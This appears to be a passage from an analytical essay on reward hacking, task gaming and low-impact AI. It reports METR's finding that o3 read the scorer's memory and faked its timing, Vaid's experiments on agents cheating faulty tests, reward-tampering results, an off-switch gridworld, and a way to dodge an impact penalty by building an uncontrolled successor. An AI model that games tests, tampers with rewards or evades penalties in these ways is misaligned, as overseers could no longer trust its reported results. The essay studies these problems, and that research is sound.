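Skalse and colleagues noted that people often hope to give an AI a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without writing down everything else they care about. If one treats the narrow reward as a proxy for all of those values, the theorem implies that the two are practically always hackable. They acknowledged that this may be less alarming than it sounds, because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even when the only problem is a policy that training would never find. For example, an agent learning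 to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward gives that policy a low score. A hackable pair of reward functions therefore does not guarantee that any system will hack.

### A rival definition

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) criticizes the 2022 definition as too strict to be useful and incomplete in two ways. First, the definition doesn't specify what makes a proxy reasonable. Training a system on the exact opposite of what you want will give terrible results, but few people would call that reward hacking. Second, it doesn't specify how bad the results have to be. Optimizing an imperfect proxy rarely gives the best possible outcome, and a good but suboptimal outcome does not seem to be a hack.

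Their solution is to choose a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive or the way a language model answers before reinforcement learning. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In a 2025 talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explained that the base policy stands for the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward.

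In a traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is reasonable. Cars optimized for it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a pandemic simulator, an insulin controller, a language model and a small grid world.

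The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize policies for visiting situations that the base policy rarely visits. Let *r* be the correlation, let *P* be the improvement in the proxy and let χ² (chi-squared) measure how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the old one's. Measuring improvements in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward improves by at least

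(1/*r*) × (*P* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)).

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward has improved by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25, the formula gives −1.25, so the same gain in the proxy no longer guarantees any improvement in the true reward. In the traffic simulator, training with this kind of penalty brought the true reward to about −1,150, which is better than the base policy's.

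The two definitions disagree about ordinary cases. In the made-up example from the discussion of overoptimization, the true reward is *d* − 0.1*d*² after an amount *d* of optimization. By the time *d* is 7, the true reward has fallen from its peak of 2.5 to 2.1. This already meets Skalse and colleagues' condition, because the proxy rose while the true reward fell. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only when *d* passes 10 and the true reward drops below its starting value. A developer deciding when to stop training needs to know about the fall from 2.5 to 2.1, but one deciding whether to discard the trained system may care only whether it is worse than the starting point.

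Laidlaw and colleagues also slightly overstated their criticism. They wrote that a proxy is unhackable in the 2022 sense only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, which ignores the exception for finite lists of policies. Their own definition has the opposite weakness, because what counts as reward hacking depends on which base policy the researcher picks. Both definitions require a reward function that someone optimized a system for, which became a problem when people started to use "reward hacking" for the behaviour of finished language models.

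### Language models that cheat on tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, often gives models a programming task and a program that scores the result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model's code searched the running scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of computing it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure time accurately, so the code appeared almost infinitely fast.

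When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, had no concept of a race. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said its work would help scientists. The rate varied greatly between tasks, from 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks to every run of one task from another collection, where o3 could see the whole scoring program.

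METR called all of this reward hacking, but acknowledged in a footnote that the term doesn't quite fit. METR scores a model without training it, so o3 received no reward for a high score. METR used the term because it inferred that o3 had probably learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and had carried the habit over to similar tests. On one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR also counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behavior, but conceded that it is unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist can be cheating.

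The researcher Steven Byrnes had objected to this usage a little earlier, in spring 2025, in his forum thread *steve2152's Shortform*. He defined reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the reward's designer did not want. People were complaining that o3 lied and cheated when they used it, but there was no reward to hack at that point. Byrnes accepted that o3 might have learned this by cheating successfully in training. But OpenAI might instead have used a training process in which cheating never worked, and this might have made the model pursue success so strongly that it cheated elsewhere. Calling the behaviour "reward hacking" assumes the first explanation without evidence.

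Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the evidence was better than Byrnes thought. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had said reward hacking during training led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write code that handles only the test cases, and that OpenAI had suggested something similar. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training causes such behavior, but still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 had "reward-hacked" by editing some tests.

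Another participant, Rauno Arike, blamed the habit of treating "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. He proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" wherever a system satisfies the letter of an objective, including one written in a prompt. Byrnes answered with an imaginary customer, Harry, who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." Byrnes argued that if o3 deletes the tests, it has not satisfied the letter of Harry's request, so this isn't specification gaming either. Arike agreed, and said that deleting tests when asked to debug code is simply a failure to follow instructions. He would use "specification gaming" if Harry had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass. Arike thought adding "Don't cheat" to that request would make it a corner case, because the answer would depend on what the phrase implies.

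The best defence of the broad usage came from a participant called Kei. Suppose Kei builds a test environment, and a model gets a high score in it by doing something Kei didn't want. Kei then gives the environment to a friend, who may or may not train a model on the scores. It would be odd if nobody could say whether the model had gamed the test until the friend decided whether to train on it. This is a good argument for having a word that describes the behaviour regardless of its cause, but a weaker one for making "reward hacking" that word. By the end of the exchange, Kei was leaning towards "specification gaming" for the general case and "reward hacking" for training.

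### Task gaming

A March 2026 forum post gave separate names to the two things Byrnes and Kei had been discussing. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that earns high reward but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Nobody can diagnose this from the finished model alone, because it also depends on the reward function used in training and the reward the developers wanted. "Task gaming" means cheating on a task given to the model in words, and people can observe it without knowing anything about training.

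Either can occur without the other. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers containing the word "genuinely", training will produce a system that overuses the word without cheating on any task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes another example, which OpenAI provided in April 2026. OpenAI had wanted to give its models a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model it built for this scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several models began mentioning goblins excessively. The reward was at fault, but a model that added a goblin to a recipe was not cheating the user.

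Conversely, a model can cheat on tasks even if no faulty reward taught it to. The March 2026 post cites experiments in which training on documents about reward hacking made models game tasks, and others in which models learned to game tasks despite perfect outcome labels in training. It also mentions speculation that correct rewards for solving hard problems teach persistence, which later turns into cheating when a problem has no honest solution.

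| Case | Did a faulty reward teach it? | Does the model cheat on a stated task? |
|---|---|---|
| Overusing "genuinely", or mentioning goblins | Yes | No |
| Cheating learned from documents about reward hacking | No | Yes |
| Cheating on tests after training rewarded the same trick | Yes | Yes |
| o3 deleting Harry's tests | Unknown | Yes |

Developers can repair a faulty reward so that it stops teaching models to cheat, but this does nothing about cheating that came from documents or from misplaced persistence. For those cases, the post suggests making models less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit that they failed a task. It recommends reserving "reward hacking" for the fault in training, because this use is closest to the formal definitions, and calling the rest task gaming. In the comments, a reader quoted METR's footnote, and the post's author replied that METR's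 results did not fully support its inference about where the cheating came from, for the same reason Byrnes had given.

The two categories become similar for a model that cares about reward itself. Such a model might flatter a user during training because it has worked out that flattery scores well, and this would be cheating at the task of earning reward. The post argues that researchers had not yet seen a model like this and should not choose vocabulary that assumes one exists.

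### Did the word "reward" mislead readers?

In a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target", alignment researcher Alex Turner had argued against expecting such models. He wrote that reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. This contradicted the common assumption that a system trained with rewards must end up wanting reward, as the wirehead rats wanted current. A robot rewarded for cleaning might come to want clean rooms, or to like mopping, and need never care about the reward itself.

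When language models began to cheat on tests, people asked Turner whether "reward hacking" had proved him wrong. He answered that the question confused two meanings of "reward". The 2016 definition covers both a system that tries to raise its reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its score, and one that finds an unintended way to pass a test. His essay had been about the first kind, and nearly everything people had observed was the second. If everyone had said "specification gaming", he argued, few would have thought that cheating models contradicted him.

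There is decent evidence that the word misled people. Turner had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered that his essay was not about this kind of cheating. If the word misled him, it probably misled others. But his account of the 2016 paper isn't quite right. Amodei and colleagues sorted cases by what had gone wrong in the design, not by the agent's goals, and a robot might overwrite its score without valuing reward for its own sake.

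Some of the people who disagreed with Turner had understood him, so better vocabulary wouldn't settle their disputes. One commenter thought that o3 did optimize for reward in a weak sense, because it seemed to want to "solve the task", it invented tricks that training had probably never rewarded, and its idea of solving the task was closer to what a scoring program checks than to what a person means. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected the trend to make training dangerous for similar reasons. On another thread, a critic insisted that reward is the optimization target for humans and language models, and that Turner's argument applied only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents.

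Another commenter asked whether a model was gaming a specification or attacking the reward if it had to make a program run quickly and instead changed the timer so that it always returned zero. A reply suggested tracing the chain of causes from the world to the reward signal to find where the model had intervened. It classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. Everitt and colleagues had already named this category input tampering, but it has no obvious place in Turner's two-way division.

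Turner also cited an experiment as evidence that models don't seek reward. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit in serious ways, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. By Turner's count, a model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, agrees that the rate was low but calls it "non-negligible". It considers the finding striking because nobody had trained the models to rewrite a reward function, and adds that standard countermeasures did not eliminate the behaviour. It also doubts that anything like the artificial series of environments would arise naturally. Turner wanted to know whether training makes models primarily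 want reward, and even ten times his count would be only one trial in about 400. The review instead asked whether models can generalize from petty cheating to tampering, which a handful of cases is enough to show.

But the experiment is weaker evidence for Turner's view than it appears from the figure, because a model could care about reward and, instead of tampering, choose whichever answer it expects the grader to like. Turner acknowledged that researchers had no data on this, since different motives can produce identical behaviour. He also thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models read about reward-seeking AIs before their reinforcement learning begins.

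In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reported tests of o3. As Rogero summarizes them, the researchers fine-tuned the model to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then observed what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is evidence against the general claim that training does not make models seek reward. But it doesn't meet the conditions Turner had set for admitting that his prediction had failed. Those include the model trying to influence the reward signal itself, which is different from following the grader's preferences. The result also doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake. A forum writer who discussed reward-seeking in an OpenAI model noted that nobody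 can yet tell whether a real model values reward in itself or as a means to something else.

### The terms in late 2026

Researchers have not adopted the March 2026 post's proposal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour published in August, gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking. It divides cases into flawed rewards, where the designer should change what earns points, and flawed environments, where the designer should fix a bug or state a rule. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. In September, *The Troy Moment* (2026) used both terms together for agents that face impossible programming tasks, although its experiments vary the information agents receive during use, not how they were trained.

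Researchers still use the narrow sense when they control the training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) defines a true reward and a misspecified one for each task. In one task, the true reward is 1 if an answer stays within a word limit, and the misspecified reward is 1 if it exceeds the limit. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition. It isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the misspecified reward is the opposite of what the designer wants and so was never a reasonable proxy. Setting the two rewards in conflict makes hacking easy to measure, but the model in this task has no loophole to discover and only has to learn to write long answers.

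*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), also from October, cites Amodei and colleagues, then Skalse and colleagues, and studies cheating using theories from criminology about why people break rules under pressure. It draws hypotheses from these theories without claiming that machines are offenders. The theories make sense for task gaming, where there is a rule to break, but they would have made little sense for the boat.

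Rogero uses "reward hacking" most broadly, for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. His survey includes the boat, the goblins, and OpenAI models that in July 2026 attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. It also includes a system, trained without reinforcement learning, that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them. Rogero reports conflicting findings on whether more capable models reward hack more. The term is so broad that some of the disagreement may come from studies counting different things.

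The clearest recent case of task gaming was published under the old name, "reward hacking." *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments run in November on about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

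Vaid defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded, and cites both the 2016 paper and Skalse and colleagues. But the agents received no reward and their weights stayed fixed, so the experiment did not train them to cheat. It changed the information they saw. Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Vaid suggests that the agents read acceptance as permission, and that the record also showed them a method that worked. The second explanation is needed because an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated.

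By Byrnes's reasoning about Harry, this may not be specification gaming either, because the agents passed the test but broke an explicit rule in their instructions. The answer depends on whether one treats the test or the instructions as the specification. Repairing the reward that trained these models might make them less inclined to cheat, but it could not explain why the same model behaved so differently alone and in a team. The models also differed greatly from one another, and Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

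## Did "avoiding side effects" keep the idea of a low-impact AI?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong asked LessWrong for help with the mathematics of reduced impact in a superintelligence. If such an AI wanted to cover the universe with smiley faces, he wrote, it wouldn't matter who became the next US president, because the AI's goal would be the most important fact about the future. He defined a reduced-impact AI as one whose goal you could learn without learning much about the future, since the world with the AI in it would be much like the world without it. He hoped that such an AI would give people time to correct their mistakes. Nick Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "domesticity".

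Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked the idea out more fully. Their examples are ordinary requests that become dangerous when the machine is very powerful. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill her, which would destroy the cancer cells too. One remedy is to keep adding conditions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein left the goal as it was and subtracted a penalty:

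U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily that impact is penalized. The task score has a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while the penalty has no limit. A slightly better task score therefore can't make up for an enormous impact.

Measuring an AI's impact requires a baseline, meaning another world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI was never turned on. The signal that turns it on would pass through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of getting lost. The AI would forecast the future both for the case where the signal arrives and for the case where it is lost, and try to keep the two forecasts close.

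Comparing them atom by atom is useless, because anything the AI does eventually moves atoms everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing each possible world w by a list V_w of billions of assorted quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One measure of impact is then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

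the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any list of values. Suppose, for illustration, that the only entry is whether Shanghai closes up or down on a certain day. If the probability of "up" is 0.500 with the AI off and 0.501 with it on, R is 0.001. If the AI plans to seize the exchange and shut it, that probability might fall to 0, and R would be 0.5. Nobody has to care about the brightness of the South Pole for this to work. The list only has to be so long and varied that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing something on it.

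The Arbital wiki's page on the same idea, *Low impact*, defines a low-impact agent as one intended to avoid "disastrous side effects" by avoiding large side effects in general. So the forums used "side effects" too, although it is unclear whether this page or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came first. The page also gives the main reason for wanting such an agent. Which changes are bad depends on complicated human values, and anyone who lists the bad changes may leave out a catastrophic one. "Change as little as possible" might have a simple core that a machine could learn without first learning what people value. An AI that had learned this and was told to paint all cars pink would not use tiny self-replicating machines that kept replicating after they had painted the last car.

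### From the universe to the vase

Amodei and colleagues kept the penalty but used it for a different purpose, to spare designers from having to list everything a robot shouldn't damage. If an objective covers only one part of a room, like that of their box-moving robot, it gives no weight to the rest, so the robot may do great damage for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase in its path, but probably not for every socket, wall and piece of furniture. Amodei and colleagues thought one general penalty might work for many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture.

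"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the term "impact regularizer". In machine learning, a regularizer is an extra term that discourages extreme solutions. The paper thus kept the word "impact", but it mentioned "low impact agents" only once, when citing Armstrong's 2012 post.

Measuring a robot's impact also requires a baseline. A robot that tries to keep the room as it was at the start will resist all change, including changes that other people make. It is better to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. The measurement also depends on how the room is described, because a spinning fan can be described as always changing or always the same.

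"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed penalizing influence itself. For example, a cleaning robot would ideally not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never meant to pour the water out. The paper considered using empowerment, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions control its future. But it noted that a button that cuts off power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, and that an agent penalized for empowerment might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

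A broken vase is a by-product of the robot's task, whereas seizing a power station would help an AI make more paperclips. A general penalty on change would discourage both, but an experiment with vases shows only whether the penalty prevents accidental damage. Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Arbital's low-impact AI was meant to avoid the need to judge which effects are harmful or welcome.

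### Relative reachability

Most of the research that followed used gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracted a measure of deviation from a baseline, multiplied by a weight β, from the task reward. β should let an agent break eggs for an omelette, which earns a large reward, but not break a vase to save a few steps.

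An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Its defect is that every irreversible act counts the same, so the agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead asked how many situations the agent could still bring about:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here s_t is the current state of the room, s′_t is the baseline state, and S is the set of all states. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. If speed doesn't matter, R(x; y) is 1 when the agent can certainly get there and 0 when it can't.

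In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it to the right, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. If 90 remain reachable after the push to the right and 60 after the push into the corner, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.1 and 0.4. The cruder measure gives 1 for both, because the agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push. In the experiments, agents with the cruder penalty pushed the box into the corner, and agents with relative reachability did not.

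Krakovna and colleagues separately showed that a bad baseline can give an agent harmful incentives. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that compares the room with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because many states become unreachable once the customer eats it. They called this interference. Comparing the room with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another, which they called offsetting. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

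*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided both incentives with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, and putting it back would only add to the penalty. A later version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper adopted a variant of this baseline.

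### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Besides its real reward R, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and afterwards did its best for that auxiliary goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

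and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division makes the penalty independent of the units in which the auxiliary rewards happen to come, and λ sets its weight.

Made-up numbers can show how this affects the robot with a vase in its way. Each route counts as a single action to keep the arithmetic short. The direct route earns a task reward of 1, and the detour earns 0.9 because it takes longer. There are three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.5.

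| | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Reach the window | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Reach the door | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Penalty divided by 20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0 | 0.725 | 0.85 |

The robot goes around the vase. It would go through the vase if λ were below about 0.22, and it would do nothing if λ were above 9. The penalty also counts the move that brought the robot closer to the window, although that move made the robot more capable.

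In this example, one auxiliary goal involves the vase, but in the experiments Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random. Five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A robot stuck behind a crate is worse at nearly everything, so an agent that protects its ability to achieve random goals will probably also protect its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

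In the five gridworlds used to test the method, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person walking back and forth, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or block a pallet moving towards someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
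| Attainable utility, without planning | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility, with planning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch test shows why the penalty counts gains. An agent that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase. The agent without planning failed because it looked only one step ahead, and shutdown was two steps away. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the results in the table reflect those two choices more than reachability itself.

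### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete tasks that it might receive in future.

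On its own, this reward leads to interference, because an agent that might later need the sushi has a reason to take it from the customer. To prevent this, they imagined a second agent that had done nothing so far. In a world without chance events, the extra reward is

r_aux = β D Σᵢ F(i) γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the real agent would need for it, and n′ᵢ is the number the idle agent would need. The discount γ is slightly below 1, β is a weight, and D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that.

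Suppose γ is 0.9 and the future task is to fill the vase. If the real agent needs three steps and the idle one five, the task contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the real agent has broken the vase, it can never finish, and the task contributes 0. If the vase would have broken anyway, the idle agent can never finish, and the task contributes 0 whatever the real agent does. The real agent therefore gains nothing by saving things that would have been lost without it, including the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness. In those environments, the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

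An agent with no extra reward caused one side effect per episode in a room with a vase, one in a room with a box, two in a puzzle where it had to collect coins among two boxes, and three in a similar puzzle with three boxes. The exact method caused none, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A version that estimated the rewards with small neural networks caused 0.12, 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode in the four environments, respectively.

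Armstrong and Levinstein measured how different the world would be, whereas all three methods from Krakovna's and Turner's groups measured how much the agent's own options would change. Options are far easier to compute and don't require anyone to choose billions of quantities, but they are a proxy for the state of the world only as long as the two change together.

### The forum problems that reached the papers

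The choice of baseline passed from the forum literature into the later papers, and Krakovna's group and Turner's group both cited Armstrong and Levinstein for it. Offsetting has a close forum counterpart on Arbital, which uses the same word and gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

Interference also has a counterpart on Arbital, though the gridworld version is milder. Arbital describes an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything in the state it would have had if the AI had done nothing. Because weather is chaotic, even the AI's smallest action disturbs it, so the AI might build a weather-control system to stop its later actions from disturbing the weather again. One commenter had made the same objection to Armstrong's 2012 post, adding that a huge penalty over the whole world seemed likely to produce an AI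 that exerts a lot of power. Comparing the world with one where the AI never acted protects the sushi in the gridworld, where nothing is chaotic, but it doesn't solve the problem Arbital describes.

Other problems raised on the forums did not carry over to the papers. Another commenter in 2012 pointed out that anybody who knew whether the AI was on could probably blackmail it. A blackmailer could, for instance, threaten to do something drastic only if the AI was running, which would make the worlds with and without the AI running very different and the penalty very large. Blackmail requires someone who understands the penalty, so it can't happen in these gridworlds, where the only people are customers and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

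Several AIs may also have a large impact together when each one's impact is small. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this. Suppose two AIs share the job of painting 1,000 cars, and each would paint all of them if the other stopped. Each compares the world with one in which it does nothing, finds 1,000 painted cars in both, and concludes that it has no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to use this effect by having two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser that could deflect an asteroid. Each AI would act as if the other were off and the laser were bound to miss. Armstrong and Levinstein also listed the effect as a danger and proposed making each AI indifferent to the others. They warned, however, that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it is unsafe, even if it still isn't safe. The gridworlds contain one learning agent each, so this problem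 can't arise in them.

Arbital's most general warning is that an AI held back by an imperfect measure of impact has a reason to look for plans whose impact the measure misses. A commenter on the 2012 post made the same point using Goodhart's law. This worry partly reached the papers, since the rescued vase that goes back on its belt is a small example of an agent lowering its measured impact in an unwanted way. But the researchers found that gap themselves and designed a test environment around it, whereas Arbital's concern was that a smarter AI would find gaps its designers had not imagined.

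### The case against impact measures

Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner but doubted that work on impact measures would bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. He worried that it might divert attention from better approaches and bring in dubious philosophical assumptions. Turner asked publicly why people were pessimistic about impact measures and offered some reasons. A penalty puts developers at a disadvantage, so those in competition have an incentive to weaken it or leave it out, and the first to weaken it too much could cause the disaster that everyone else had avoided.

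Paul Christiano, who had contributed to both the 2012 post and the 2016 paper, doubted that the penalty suited the most likely kind of disaster. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people could no longer follow or steer it. People would be using AI to negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and he asked what "low impact" would mean there. He thought the penalty made sense if everyone had decided not to transform the world and feared doing it by accident, a situation he considered unlikely.

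Defenders replied that a penalty didn't need to solve the whole problem. One forum writer suggested applying it only while developers train and test systems whose aims they don't yet understand.

By 2021 Turner and others had moved attainable utility preservation into more complex simulations, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the remaining problems. One is that doing nothing is not always safe, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Another is that an agent should sometimes offset, or undo, its own effects. Krakovna and colleagues had described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that knocks over a vase. Closing the door and returning the rescued vase to its belt both undo the agent's own effects, but people want only the door closed.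 The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do either, and going back to the older baseline restores both incentives. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal model to separate the consequences of finishing a task from those of the steps taken on the way, but only for tasks with a clear end.

Their most damaging objection concerns which effects are bad. Suppose a chemical plant can use a process that releases 10 tonnes of toxic waste or an equally productive one that releases 40 tonnes of oxygen. An AI penalized for the mass of its waste will choose the toxic process, and a larger penalty will only make it shut down the plant. To choose correctly, the AI needs some notion of value, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital had already discussed this problem. If an AI uses nanomachines to paint cars pink, people will notice the color, and the nanomachines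 may go on replicating. Both are consequences of the painting, and it is hard to permit the first and forbid the second without saying which is good.

Arbital's fallback was to use the measure to decide which parts of a plan a human should check. Lindner and colleagues, who don't cite Arbital, made almost the same suggestion, that a high penalty could be a signal to ask the designer. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review that cites both traditions, adds the defence that people disagree less about whether an act is momentous than about whether it is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act. A machine might therefore learn from people what counts as impact more easily than it could learn their values, though it would still be learning something about human judgement.

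### From impact to power

Turner accepted that a low-impact AI might not be able to do anything very ambitious, but said this had little to do with why the subject excited him. He had come to think that the mathematics explained what power is and why agents with different goals would seek it. An agent is powerful if it can collect a lot of reward under many different reward functions, and attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for gaining or losing that ability. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) incorporates the 2019 paper into this broader subject, which is much closer to Armstrong's superintelligence than the vase example was.

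It also made one gap in the measure more important. Naiff and Goel describe an argument that Armstrong published on LessWrong in 2020. An agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can build a second machine that has those abilities and isn't under its control. The agent's own options barely change, so it incurs almost no penalty. This gets around the penalty for gaining abilities, which was meant to restrain power, but not the penalty for losing them. A list of billions of facts about the world would not have this gap, because changes to those facts would count whichever machine made them.

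Naiff and Goel also extended the idea to language models. They described ChatGPT's makers as having chosen to treat some outputs, such as acting as a romantic partner, as side effects. When ChatGPT declines such a conversation, it is in effect choosing to do nothing. They proposed training models on people's ratings of overall impact instead of on separate kinds of forbidden output, but warned that a model might learn to manipulate the check.

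Researchers have continued to work on the penalty, including the old problem of how to choose its weight. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined starting with a very high weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They feared that one small reduction might take the AI from useless to dangerous. Turner's gridworlds suggested a smoother transition, but a mistake there harmed only a crate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values in Turner's penalty with any scoring function and adjusts the weight, λ, while the system is running, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee is useful when occasional mistakes are tolerable, but it would not have reassured Armstrong, who worried about an AI whose first mistake could be catastrophic.

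## What changed when optimization daemons became mesa-optimizers?

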